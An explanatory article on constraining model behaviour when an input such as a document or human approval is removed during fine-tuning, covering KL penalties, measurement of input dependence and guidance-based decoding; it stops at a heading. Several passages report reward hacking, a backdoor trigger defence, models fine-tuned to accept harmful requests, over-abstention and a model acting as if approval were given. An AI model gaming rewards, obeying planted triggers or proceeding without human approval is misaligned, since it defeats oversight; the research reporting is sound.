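# Anchoring counterfactual behavior during fine-tuning as an alignment tool

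## What it means to constrain a model's behavior on a changed input

Fine-tuning is further training that adapts an existing AI model to a task, a style or a set of rules. Developers want to change only part of the model's behavior, and they usually protect the rest by penalizing how far the model's outputs move overall. Anchoring counterfactual behavior is more targeted. The developer picks one part of the input, such as a document, an instruction or a human approval, and adds a training term that constrains what the model does when that part is missing or different. Depending on the term, the model learns to rely on that part, to ignore it, or to behave without it much as it did before fine-tuning.

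### Outputs with and without a context

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and this set of probabilities is its next-token distribution. Software picks one token from the distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again, and so builds the answer one token at a time. The probability of a whole answer is therefore a product, as in the RLHF Book's *Definitions*, an appendix to Nathan Lambert's textbook on training models with human feedback:

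$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_t p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_t$ is token number $t$ of the answer, and $y_{<t}$ stands for the answer's earlier tokens.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, split the prompt into a request $x$ and a context $c$, the part of the input whose influence one wants to control. The output with context is $p(y \mid x, c)$, and the output without it is $p(y \mid x)$. The second expression is what the model outputs when it receives the request alone, not an average over all the documents that might have come with the request. A counterfactual input is the original input with the context removed, replaced or altered.

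If a model's outputs with and without the context are identical, the context has no effect on the answer. The context can have too little effect even when it contains the answer. Shi and colleagues gave LLaMA, a language model from Meta, a document stating that Argentina won the World Cup in 1978, 1986 and 2022, and asked how many World Cups Argentina had won. The model still answered "Two", in part because its training data was out of date.

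### Fine-tuning and the usual penalty

Supervised fine-tuning shows the model example answers and adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its outputs, to make those answers more probable. With $\theta$ for the parameters, training minimizes

$$L_{\text{task}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,c,y)} \sum_t \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, c, y_{<t})$$

In reinforcement learning, the model instead writes its own answers, and training raises the probability of those that earn a high reward. Either way, the objective covers only the prompts in the training set. But all prompts run through the same parameters, so training on questions with documents also changes the answers to questions without documents, in ways nobody specified.

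To keep track of such movement, developers save a frozen reference model, a fixed copy from before fine-tuning, written $p_0$ below. They run both models on the same prompt and measure how far apart the two distributions are, usually by KL divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_y P(y) \log \frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are equal. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. The order of the distributions matters. If $P$ gives the right answer 90% of the time and $Q$ gives it 50% of the time, $\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q)$ is 0.37 nats and $\mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, P)$ is 0.51. According to Lambert's *Lecture 10*, putting the target distribution first penalizes the trained model for failing to cover anything the target contains, while putting the trained model first penalizes it for producing things the target rarely would.

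The policy KL penalty has the trained model first. ("Policy" is the reinforcement learning word for the model in training.) For prompts that include a context, the standard objective in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, becomes

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,c,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(\cdot \mid x,c) \,\|\, p_0(\cdot \mid x,c)\big)\big]$$

where $r$ is the reward and $\beta$ sets the price of moving away from the reference. The textbook's reason for the penalty is that rewards often come from a second, imperfect model, and a policy that maximizes such a reward alone may learn to exploit its errors.

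The penalty limits how much a model changes, but not in what way. Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, added a KL penalty while fine-tuning two small models on mathematics and programming, then tested behaviors such as refusal of harmful requests, truthfulness and flattery of the user. Scores moved by an average of 4.68 percentage points with no penalty and 2.29 with the strongest one, but the penalty reduced improvements as well as damage.

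The penalty does not reliably stop reward hacking either, where a model gives answers that earn reward without being good. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports similar reward hacking at penalty weights from 0.001 to 0.1 in a model trained against a weak AI judge. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that the penalty eliminated hacking on a coding task, but also prevented most of the accuracy gain that training would otherwise have produced. Many developers now leave the penalty out. Lambert lists the recipes for GLM-5 and Kimi K3, two large Chinese models, among those without one.

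### Two models that the penalty cannot tell apart

Suppose a base model answers a set of questions correctly 50% of the time when the prompt includes a relevant document and 10% of the time when it doesn't. Two developers fine-tune it on the questions with their documents, and both reach 90% accuracy when the documents are included. One model has become better at reading documents and still scores 10% without them. The other has memorized the answers and scores 90% with or without a document.

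Treat every answer as simply right or wrong, so that each distribution has two entries. On prompts with the document, both models have moved from the base model by the same amount:

$$0.9 \ln\frac{0.9}{0.5} + 0.1 \ln\frac{0.1}{0.5} \approx 0.37 \text{ nats}$$

Without the document, the reading model has not moved at all. The memorizing model has moved by

$$0.9 \ln\frac{0.9}{0.1} + 0.1 \ln\frac{0.1}{0.9} \approx 1.76 \text{ nats}$$

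| | Right with document | Right without | KL to base, with document | KL to base, without | KL between the model's own two outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 50% | 10% | 0 | 0 | 0.51 |
| Reading model | 90% | 10% | 0.37 | 0 | 1.76 |
| Memorizing model | 90% | 90% | 0.37 | 1.76 | 0 |

No choice of $\beta$ separates the two fine-tuned models, because the objective has no term for the prompt without the document. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) gives the best possible policy under the penalty in closed form. Each answer's probability under the reference is multiplied by $\exp(r/\beta)$, and the results are rescaled to sum to one. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong answer earns 0, a $\beta$ of about 0.46 turns the base model's even odds into nine to one. Both fine-tuned models then match the optimum exactly, each with an objective value of 0.73. Real outputs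 have many more than two possibilities, and two real models would rarely tie this exactly, but the objective would still not measure behavior on the prompt without the document.

The comparison in the table's last column needs no reference model. *RePCS* (2025) describes a detector that measures the KL between a model's outputs with and without retrieved passages, and treats a near-zero value as a sign that the model did not use them. The argument assumes that the model's internal state is a weighted mix of memorized information and information from the passages, which is a large simplification. If the passages have a weight $\eta$ of at most one half, the KL is at most $\eta^2 / (2(1-\eta))$, which is less than 0.006 nats when $\eta$ is 0.1. A near-zero value may also occur because the base model could already answer correctly without the passages. Only the comparison with the frozen reference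 shows that the model learned the answer during fine-tuning.

Removing the document does not expose every shortcut. A model could memorize all the answers and use them only when the prompt contains a document, whatever it says. It would score 90% with the document and 10% without it, just like the reading model. Catching this model requires swapping the document for one that gives a different answer. In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (2021), researchers replaced the answer's name inside the passage and checked whether models still gave the old one. They then added altered passages to the training data, equal to about 25% of the original training set. Memorized answers fell to negligible levels, and performance on unaltered questions from outside the training distribution rose by 7% on one test and 4% on another.

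### Three constraints on the changed input

Whatever a developer can measure on a counterfactual input can also go into the training loss. A context-ablated anchor holds the without-context output fixed while the with-context output trains freely:

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{task}}(\theta) + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p_0(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\big)\big]$$

The weight $\lambda$ has the same role as $\beta$. Like the policy KL penalty, this penalty uses a KL divergence to compare the model with a frozen copy, but it makes the comparison on a different prompt. That change is enough to separate the two models in the example, since the penalty is zero for the reading model and $1.76\lambda$ for the memorizing model.

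A sensitivity constraint pushes the model's two outputs apart by rewarding a large $\mathrm{KL}(p_\theta(\cdot \mid x,c) \,\|\, p_\theta(\cdot \mid x))$, so it also favors the reading model. (Classifier-free guidance widens the same gap at generation time, without training.) But a model can also widen the gap by getting worse without the context. If the reading model's score without documents fell from 10% to 1%, the gap would grow from 1.76 to 3.82 nats, though the model would read no better. *Attention Sensitivity Is Not Enough* (2026) reports a related failure, in which losses that made a model's internal attention respond more strongly to context also lowered its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Losses that tied the model to its original state preserved the score. The experiment concerned attention inside the model, not its output distribution, so it suggests a risk of sensitivity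 constraints but doesn't measure their effect directly.

An invariance constraint penalizes the gap between a model's outputs on the original and changed inputs. It is suitable when the changed context should not affect the output. *Sealing The Backdoor* (2025) applies this to image generators in which an attacker has planted a trigger word that changes the picture. It trains the model's output on the prompt with the trigger to match its output on the clean prompt. Applied to questions with accompanying documents, the same penalty would favor a model that answers from memory regardless of the document, because its gap is already zero. The right constraint can't be derived mathematically, so someone must first decide what role the context should play.

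### One penalty, several names

"Context-ablated anchor" is a description ("ablated" means removed), not a standard name. Researchers working on different problems have arrived at the penalty and named it differently, so a search for any one name will miss much of the work.

An early version comes from image generation. In *DreamBooth*, Ruiz, Li and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned image models on three to five photographs of one subject, such as a particular dog, with captions that combined a rare token and the word "dog". With only this training, the model began to draw that particular dog whenever a prompt mentioned dogs. To prevent this, they added a second loss term, the "class-specific prior preservation loss", which trained the model on pictures the original model had generated from the caption without the rare token. This term uses squared error, while the equivalent term for language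 models uses KL.

Zhao and colleagues' version for language models protects behavior under a default system prompt. They call it persona-preserving regularization. The name comes from their explanation that a habit learned under one system prompt can spread to others because training has changed a default persona that all the prompts share.

*Context-Free Synthetic Data Mitigates Forgetting* (2025) uses a closely related penalty. It estimates KL divergence from the original model on text that the original model generates without a prompt. This removes the request as well as the context, so the penalty protects the model's general abilities but doesn't isolate the role of one input.

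### Why dependence on an input matters for alignment

When a behavior depends on an input, people can change the behavior by changing the input. If a model takes its answer from a document and gets it wrong because the document is out of date, someone can correct the document. A model that has memorized the answer needs retraining, and someone first has to notice that it no longer uses the document.

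The same holds for an oversight signal, an input people use to direct or check a model, such as an approval, a correction or a statement of policy. If a model learns to carry out an action from examples in which a human always approved it first, it may have learned to act only with approval, or to act regardless. Its behavior on the training prompts would be the same in both cases. It would differ when the approval is missing, which is when the difference matters most.

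How much control an input gives has to be measured, and results so far are mixed. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to accept harmful requests in conversations with no system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation). It then accepted all of them. A system prompt telling it to refuse reduced acceptance to 26.2%, though the original model had accepted none. A malicious system prompt also raised the original model's acceptance from 0% to 76.1%, so making behavior depend on an input is only as safe as the control over who writes that input.

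A model can also learn to respond to a broader cue than the one the developer chose. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) describes an attempt to tie the bad effects of training on risky advice to one invented token, a "quarantine" marker in the system prompt. The researchers then left out the token and told the model in ordinary words that it was in quarantine, sandbox or simulation mode. Each of these three prompts produced more misaligned answers than the default prompt, although all four had produced the same low rates before the risky training. A test that only deleted the token would have missed this, because deleting it did not remove the cue the model had learned.

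## Choosing the input to remove and measuring how much the model depends on it

The quarantine-token experiment showed that the result of a counterfactual test can depend on how the researcher changes the input. A developer therefore has to decide what the changed input will look like and then what the model should output in response, and both decisions affect every later measurement.

### Four ways to change an input

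*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) defines the effect of removing part of an input as a distance between two outputs. For a request $x$ and a context $c$, this is

$$d\big(p(\cdot \mid x,c),\; p(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

where $d$ can be any measure of difference. The formula covers deletion, in which nothing takes the context's place. Researchers also use neutral replacement (something uninformative goes in its place), corruption (a damaged copy) and contradiction (a version that supports a different answer).

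Deletion tests whether the context matters at all, but it can mislead because the shortened input may be unlike anything the model saw in training. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) describes how such inputs systematically skew predictions, and gives the example of a model that predicts "healthy" from an ablated input. The change in output then reflects both the lost information and the unfamiliar input. Comparing how often the model picks each class on intact and ablated data is one way to check for this bias.

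A deleted document's content may also remain elsewhere in the conversation, quoted in a later message or summarized in an earlier answer. It can remain in the model's cache too, which stores intermediate results for each token, because the entries for tokens after the document were computed using information from it. Chlon and Huang (2026), in *When Thoughts Become Memory*, point out that hiding the document from later processing leaves this information in place. The tester has to recompute every cache entry after the deleted span.

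Neutral replacement keeps the form of the prompt, and sometimes there is no alternative. When the researchers behind *HumanVQA* (2026) tested models on questions about images with the images withheld, eight of the models could not run without one and received a uniform grey picture. But a grey picture is still a picture. Mesa-Cucalon, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?*, compared six ways of removing an image from the input of Qwen3-VL-4B, a small model that reads text and images. For each, they measured the KL divergence from the model's output on the text alone, over 100 questions:

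| How the researchers removed the image | KL from the text-only output |
|---|---|
| Masking the image tokens from attention | 0.37 |
| Average image embedding | 1.38 |
| Padding-token embedding | 1.45 |
| Black fill | 2.72 |
| Blurring | 3.14 |
| Grey fill | 3.27 |

A perfect removal would score zero, so even the best method did not remove the input completely. All six methods still ranked the questions in nearly the same order by how much the model relied on text (rank correlations with attention masking were at least 0.947). Neutral replacement is therefore better for comparing cases than for measuring absolute dependence.

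Replacement and deletion can give opposite results. *Visual Grounding in Zero-Shot Vision–Language Control* (de Curtò, Plasencia and colleagues, 2026) tested models that steered simulated vehicles from pictures. When the researchers replaced the road with a grey rectangle, a small model called SmolVLM chose the same action as before on 90% of frames. When they sent no image, it did so on only 10%. The model's choices depended mostly on receiving some image, but deletion alone would have suggested that they depended on the road.

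Another model, MiniCPM-V-4.5, passed both tests without using the scene. It chose to slow down on 142 of 144 real frames and to stop on every frame that was grey, random noise or missing. A realistic substitute is often more informative than an empty one. Here, only swapping in a frame from a different driving scenario exposed the problem, because the model's action stayed the same 98.6% of the time.

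With text, the result also depends on what replaces the removed input. In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026), researchers removed the passage that supported an answer, along with other passages on its topic, and replaced them with ten others. When the replacements were chosen at random, the models correctly declined to answer 95.0% of the time. When a search method picked them for their similarity to the question, the rate fell to between 73.8% and 76.8%. A retrieval system that misses the right passage will usually return similar ones, so the lower figures better indicate how the models would behave in use.

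Corrupting the context tests how much of it the model needs. *Seeing without Looking* (2026) found that partly degrading images often left the behavior of vision-language models intact, but removing the images completely usually did not. An unchanged answer after corruption is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't depend on the image, since enough of the image may remain. A changed answer can also mislead, because the model may be reacting to the damage itself. Cosmos3, one of the models de Curtò and colleagues tested, slowed down for a grey frame and stopped for a frame of random pixels, though neither frame showed a road.

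Contradicting the input is the most direct test of whether its content controls the answer. de Curtò and colleagues mirrored images of the road, swapping left and right. Cosmos3 and the larger Qwen2.5-VL-72B had both passed the earlier tests because they responded to the distance of the vehicle ahead. But none of their 63 decisions to steer left or right reversed when the image was mirrored.

With text, the result depends heavily on how the researcher writes the contradiction. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) compares earlier experiments that seem to disagree. *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* swapped one name inside a passage, and models kept the memorized answer 47% of the time. Xie and colleagues (2024) used fluent passages arguing for the false answer, and models followed the context 96% of the time. Another group used 50 to 100 passages instead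 of one and found memorized answers in fewer than 3.6% of cases. The models differed between experiments, but *Three Regimes* attributes the gap between the first two results to the quality of the evidence. A contradiction test therefore measures how persuasive the false document is as well as how much the model depends on documents. Following the context can also be a mistake. On questions that GPT-5.2 was supposed to answer from its own knowledge, plausible but conflicting passages cut its accuracy from 89.2% to 33.7%.

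### What the model should output without the context

Measuring dependence requires only a changed input, but training also requires a target output for that input. The context-ablated anchor takes this target from the frozen reference model's output, as Zhao and colleagues do for the default system prompt. This suits a developer who wants to add a behavior in one context and leave everything else unchanged. Because the target is fixed, small changes can't accumulate unnoticed. However, the anchor preserves the original model's faults along with its abilities. If that model confidently guessed whenever a document was missing, training will teach the new model to do the same.

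Another possible target is the current model's own output, held constant with a stop-gradient. The software computes two outputs from the same model but treats one as fixed numbers, so the term can move only the other. *Multi-Token Prediction Done Right* (2026), which uses this device to train a model on its own predictions, writes out the result. With $q$ for the fixed output, $p$ for the one in training and $\mathrm{sg}$ for the stop-gradient,

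$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\mathrm{sg}(q) \,\|\, p\big) = -\sum_v q_v \log p_v \;-\; H(q)$$

The entropy $H(q)$ is constant, which leaves the ordinary cross-entropy loss with $q$ as the target. The gradient with respect to each token's raw score is $p_v - q_v$, so training raises the scores of exactly those tokens that are less probable under $p$ than under $q$.

For an invariance constraint, the developer holds fixed the output that is already right, such as the one on a prompt with no planted trigger. For a sensitivity constraint, the developer holds the without-context output fixed so that the constraint doesn't directly reward the model for getting worse without the context. This protection is incomplete because both outputs come from the same parameters. An update aimed at one can change the other, and the next step will use the changed output as its target. A frozen copy of the model would prevent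 this drift but would require running a second model.

When an answer without evidence would be worthless or dangerous, the model can be trained to abstain. *DeFacto* (Xu, Jing and colleagues, 2025) trained a vision-language model on three versions of each image. On the intact image, the model earned a reward for the right answer. When the regions containing the evidence were masked, it earned a reward for answering "unknown" and a penalty for any guess, with a larger penalty if the guess was correct. In the third version, only irrelevant regions were masked, and the model still had to give the right answer. Without this version, the model could have learned to say "unknown" whenever it saw a mask.

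On images in which people had marked the evidence by hand, the trained model abstained 64.1% of the time when the researchers masked the evidence and 61.4% when they replaced the whole image. GRIT, a comparison model without this training, abstained 46.1% and 46.3% of the time. The training helped, but the trained model still answered more than a third of the questions when the evidence was missing.

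Training can also teach a model to abstain too often. *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026) calls this a predictable failure, because declining is an easy way to earn reward, while an answer must also be correct. To prevent it, the paper adds irrelevant passages to sufficient evidence during training and still requires an answer, so that the model doesn't learn to decline whenever the evidence is noisy.

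Some developers want a model to keep the benefit of a context after it is removed. *Cortex* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) trains the model's output without the context to match the frozen model's output with it. After 50 successive factual edits, a 14-billion-parameter model kept 88.9% of the benefit of the contexts without seeing them. This is useful for stable facts, but applying it to a human approval would teach the model to act as if approval had always been given.

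| Aim | Target for the output without the context | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Add a behavior in one context and leave the rest alone | Frozen model's output without the context | Preserves the original model's faults |
| Make two outputs agree or differ, without a second model | Current model's own output, under stop-gradient | The target drifts during training |
| Prevent answers that lack evidence | Abstention | The model declines too often |
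| Make the context unnecessary | Frozen model's output with the context | People lose the input as a means of control |

### Three measurements of dependence

The simplest measurement is the accuracy gap. With $\hat{y}$ for the model's answer and $y^*$ for the correct one,

$$\text{Gap} = \Pr\big[\hat{y}(x,c) = y^*\big] - \Pr\big[\hat{y}(x) = y^*\big]$$

(Zhao and colleagues' score for how narrowly a behavior stays within its training prompt is a similar subtraction across many system prompts.) The size of the gap depends on the questions as much as on the model, because there is little room for a gap when a model can guess about half the answers correctly. On the 960 questions of *HumanVQA*, models scored between 57% and 94% with the image and between 49% and 60% without it. On the basic questions of *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), six open models scored between 40% and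 69% with the image and between 5% and 9% without it.

A gap near zero has at least two explanations. The memorizing model in the earlier example has no gap because it scores 90% either way. Zhang and colleagues note that a model may also do badly in both conditions because it can't use the context it has, in which case the small gap reflects a lack of ability rather than independence from the context. Reporting both accuracies, instead of only the difference, distinguishes these cases.

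The gap also misses changes that cancel out, as when a document corrects ten answers and spoils ten others. The KL divergence between the two outputs registers both kinds of change and requires no answer key:

$$D = \mathbb{E}_{x,c}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid x,c) \,\|\, p(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

Chlon and Huang interpret this quantity as a form of held-out validation. In ordinary validation, one can judge a training example by leaving it out, training again and checking the loss on unseen data. Here the part in question is a piece of the context, and the tester leaves it out by running the model again, with no training at all. If $R$ is the rest of the context and $Q$ the outcome, the value of the piece $G$ is

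$$\Delta_G(Q) = \log_2 p(Q \mid R, G) - \log_2 p(Q \mid R)$$

in bits, each worth about 0.69 nats. Averaged over outcomes drawn from the model's own full-context output, $\Delta_G$ is exactly the KL divergence between the outputs with and without $G$.

As a control for form, they also delete something of the same size and kind that has no bearing on the question. One of their tests used a network that reconstructs a solid object from points on its surface. Deleting the 300 points that covered a small feature caused a loss of 17.66 bits per query at that feature, while deleting 300 points from an unchanged part of the object caused a loss of 0.001 bits. Nearly all the effect therefore came from what the points showed rather than from having fewer of them.

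A model can depend heavily on an input that makes its output worse. When Chlon and Huang gave the same network eight extra patches of points that missed the feature, its output changed a great deal and its error at the feature rose from 4.99 to 9.06 bits per site. The KL measure is therefore best reported alongside accuracy where an answer key exists.

For contradictions, the natural measure is the conflict rate. Let $c'$ be an altered context that supports $y'$, and let $y_0$ be the different answer that the model gives without any context:

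$$\text{Conflict rate} = \Pr\big[\hat{y}(x,c') = y' \;\big|\; \hat{y}(x) = y_0\big]$$

The condition restricts the test to questions where the model has a competing answer of its own. Not all of the remaining answers reflect memorization, since some will match neither $y'$ nor $y_0$, so the share that stays at $y_0$ is worth counting separately.

All measurements based on sampled answers need a check for how often the answers change by chance. In the driving experiments, replacing the picture with a grey one changed the action of Kimi-K3, a large Chinese model, on 77.1% of frames, and the effect appeared strong under a standard significance test. But when de Curtò and colleagues sent the identical picture twice, the action changed on 79.2% of frames. Subtracting this noise floor left an apparent dependence of −2.1 percentage points. Another model's outputs changed only because 54 of its 144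 replies to blank frames were unreadable, and its readable decisions showed no effect.

### What a small KL divergence guarantees

Nats are hard to interpret, but Pinsker's inequality converts them into probabilities. For any two distributions $P$ and $Q$ and any event $A$, such as "the model refuses" or "the answer is yes",

$$|P(A) - Q(A)| \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q)}$$

Suppose the KL divergence between the frozen and the fine-tuned model's without-context outputs averages 0.02 nats over a set of prompts. The average of several square roots is never more than the square root of the average, so

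$$\mathbb{E}_x\big|P_x(A) - Q_x(A)\big| \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_x\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}_x} \;\le\; \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_x[\mathrm{KL}_x]} \;=\; \sqrt{0.01} \;=\; 0.1$$

No event's probability can have shifted by more than 0.1 on average, including events that nobody tested. The bound is nearly exact in some cases, since a change from 55% to 45% has a KL divergence of almost exactly 0.02 nats.

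The guarantee applies to the average across prompts, not to each prompt. In the earlier example, going from 10% to 90% correct without the document was a change of 1.76 nats. If one prompt in 88 changed that much and the others didn't change, the average would still be 0.02 nats. For a rare but serious action, such as proceeding without approval, the largest values matter more than the average.

KL divergences add up over the tokens of an answer, so 0.02 nats per token comes to 2 nats over 100 tokens. The bound is then 1, which tells us nothing because two probabilities can never differ by more than 1. A developer who reports a small KL should state whether it is per token or per answer.

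The inequality also works in only one direction, since a large KL divergence can come from an event that has merely become very rare. If the frozen model performs an action 10% of the time and the new model performs it 0.001% of the time, the KL divergence is 0.83 nats. That is about forty times the divergence for the change from 55% to 45%, though the probability falls by about 0.1 in both cases.

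### Asking for an absence and enforcing it

All these measurements assume that whatever was removed is really gone. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, show that this assumption can fail badly when researchers try to remove the model's own written reasoning. Researchers usually measure the benefit of reasoning by comparing answers that follow written steps with direct answers. But 16 of the 20 published comparisons they reviewed left the model free to reason in writing before giving its "direct" answer.

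The experiment tested 36 models under three conditions. In the first, the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. In the second, the requested condition, it asked for only the final answer. In the third, the forced condition, the researchers wrote the opening of the answer into the model's reply and limited the rest to 16 tokens, which left no room to reason.

Qwen4-Max, a commercial model run with its reasoning mode off, was the most accurate of the 36 models. On 398 competition mathematics questions, reasoning improved its score by 2.7 percentage points over requested direct answers and by 16.0 points over forced ones. The two gains differ because the model still wrote more than 16 tokens on 79% of questions when asked for the answer alone. Across the 29 smaller open models, long "direct" answers on this benchmark were correct 38.0% of the time. On the same questions, forced answers were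 correct 17.7% of the time and answers with full reasoning 46.9%.

In about one in five pairs of models, the choice of baseline also changed which model gained more from reasoning. Small changes in wording affected the requested condition. Nearly all answers to grade-school mathematics questions were long when the prompt had no instruction about showing working, and a third were still long when the prompt banned it outright. Accuracy in the forced condition stayed between 22.8% and 25.1% under all six wordings.

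Forcing can also disturb the answer in ways unrelated to reasoning, because it starts the model's reply and cuts it short. Ariel and colleagues conclude that neither baseline isolates the effect of reasoning, and they recommend the one that matches how the model will run in practice. The same distinction applies to other inputs. A document that the model is told to ignore is still in the prompt and can affect the answer.

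### Attention to a context and use of it

Attention weights may not show whether a language model is using its context, even if they change when the context changes, so measuring the model's outputs is still necessary. The model uses these weights to determine how much each earlier token contributes to the next step, and they are easy to record and train on.

*Attention Sensitivity Is Not Enough*, the source of the earlier warning about attention losses, tests this inference with pairs of prompts. One prompt contains four worked examples with correct labels, and the other contains the same examples with the labels shuffled. The attention measure is the average distance between the final token's attention weights on the two prompts,

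$$\mathrm{ICS} = \mathbb{E}\,\big\| a(\text{correct}) - a(\text{shuffled}) \big\|_2$$

taken over the middle layers of the model. It can't exceed $\sqrt{2}$, about 1.414. The behavioral measure is the difference in accuracy between the same two prompts.

The researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, an older open model, with an added reward for a high attention score. The score rose from 0.516 to 1.413, almost its maximum. The behavioral gap on held-out questions ended at −0.010, so correct examples helped no more than shuffled ones. Accuracy on MMLU fell from 37.1% early in training to 27.9% (guessing gives 25%). The most heavily weighted token was one of the labels 58% of the time before training and 26% afterwards. Attention had moved to punctuation and other text that differed in position but carried no information about the answer.

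This shows that attention sensitivity can nearly triple without any increase in behavioral use. The training didn't necessarily destroy behavioral use, because three versions of the model fine-tuned without the attention reward also had gaps close to zero on these questions, between 0.005 and 0.035. On a simpler task with arbitrary labels, the model with the attention reward had the largest gap of the four, at 0.352, but the difference from the original model's 0.306 was within the margin of error.

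## Strengthening an input at generation time

A developer can make a model use a context more without training the model. Software can run the model with and without the context, calculate how the context changed each token's probability, and exaggerate that change before picking the next token. It then appends the token to both inputs and repeats the process.

### Two methods with one formula

Classifier-free guidance began in image generation, where models often ignored parts of a prompt. Sanchez, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance*, applied it to language models. With $c$ for the whole prompt, the guided probability $q(y)$ of the next token satisfies

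$$\log q(y) = \log p(y) + \gamma\,\big[\log p(y \mid c) - \log p(y)\big] + \text{constant}$$

The constant makes the probabilities sum to one. The prompt has no effect when the guidance strength $\gamma$ is 0, its ordinary effect when $\gamma$ is 1, and a stronger effect when $\gamma$ is higher.

The formula comes from Bayes' rule. The ratio $p(y \mid c)/p(y)$ is proportional to the probability that the prompt was $c$, given that the next token is $y$. Guidance therefore favors tokens that make the prompt easier to guess. An older image method trained a separate classifier to estimate that probability, which is why the newer method is called "classifier-free". Image models need special training before they can run without a prompt, but a language model can start from a shorter text.

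Context-aware decoding, from Shi and colleagues, keeps the request $x$ and removes only the context $c$:

$$q(y) = \mathrm{softmax}\big[(1+\alpha)\, z(y \mid x,c) - \alpha\, z(y \mid x)\big]$$

Here $z$ is the model's raw score for each token, and softmax turns these scores into probabilities. A decoding weight $\alpha$ of 0 gives ordinary generation.

Both methods belong to a single family:

$$q(y) \;\propto\; p(y \mid x)^{1-t}\; p(y \mid x,c)^{t}$$

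For classifier-free guidance, $t = \gamma$ and $x$ is empty. For context-aware decoding, $t = 1 + \alpha$. Values of $t$ between 0 and 1 blend the two outputs, and values above 1 extrapolate past the with-context output. Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware*, prove that extrapolation minimizes

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(q \,\|\, p(\cdot \mid x,c)\big) - \eta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(q \,\|\, p(\cdot \mid x)\big), \qquad t = \frac{1}{1-\eta}$$

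The result stays near the with-context output while moving away from the other one, and $t = 2$ corresponds to $\eta = 1/2$.

Guidance strengthens the influence of whichever part of the input the software removes for comparison. In their benchmark tests, Sanchez and colleagues removed everything except the prompt's last token, so guidance amplified the question along with any document or instruction. Context-aware decoding amplifies only the document. Both methods can only amplify a dependence the model already has. If the context doesn't change the model's output distribution, the distributions with and without it are the same, and amplification has no effect at any strength.

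Early results were promising. With $\gamma = 1.5$, Sanchez and colleagues raised LLaMA-7B's accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage from 73.6% to 81.3%, although its accuracy on the factual questions in TriviaQA fell from 56.0% to 52.7%. Low strengths improved results on grade-school mathematics, but high strengths worsened them. Shi and colleagues used $\alpha = 0.5$ for summaries and $\alpha = 1$ for passages that contradict the model's memory. On NQ-Swap, a set of questions whose passages contain a substituted name, their method raised the rate at which LLaMA-30B gave the passage's answer from 9.6% to 37.7%. These figures come from models that often ignored their documents, and newer models have since shown much less favorable results.

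### A worked example, and why implausible tokens rise

Suppose four tokens could come next. A is the document's answer, B is the memorized answer, C is a filler word, and D is a token that makes no sense here. The $t = 0$ row is the model's output without the document, the $t = 1$ row is its output with the document, and the formula gives the other rows.

| Strength | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
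| $t=0$ (no document) | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.0499 | 0.0001 |
| $t=1$ (document, no guidance) | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| $t=1.5$ | 0.65 | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| $t=2$ | 0.60 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.30 |
| $t=3$ | 0.08 | 0.001 | 0.0005 | 0.91 |

At $t = 2$, each token's weight is the square of its with-context probability divided by its without-context probability. The weights are 2.025 for A, 0.282 for B, 0.050 for C and 1.000 for D. Dividing by their sum gives A a probability of about 0.60, so it overtakes B as intended, but D also rises from 0.01 to about 0.30.

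D rises because the formula depends on ratios. The document made A 4.5 times as probable and D 100 times as probable. D was still very unlikely, but the formula treats a meaningful hundredfold rise the same as noise in a tiny probability. The logarithm of the odds between any two tokens changes linearly with $t$, so one can calculate where their order switches. A passes B at $t = 1.04$, so a little guidance would have been enough here. D passes A at $t = 2.23$.

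A plausibility threshold prevents this by discarding tokens that were already improbable with the context. A common rule keeps only tokens with at least a tenth of the leading token's probability. The cutoff in the example is 0.049, so C, at 0.05, is kept and D is discarded. At $t = 2$, A then has a probability of 0.86 and B has 0.12. Keeping a fixed number of top tokens is less reliable, because a top-ten list would still include D, which ranks fourth.

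Jiang and colleagues saw similar failures in real models. As $t$ increased to 2, Mistral-7B began to produce rows of underscores and scraps of website boilerplate. Llama3-8B correctly answered "Sudan" when asked which country has the most pyramids, but then went on copying from the document, because the document had made continuing slightly more probable than stopping. Qwen2.5-7B stopped too early and shortened "Greenland shark" to "Greenland". A plausibility threshold is unlikely to fix the last two problems, since continuing and stopping can both be plausible.

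### Setting the strength at each token

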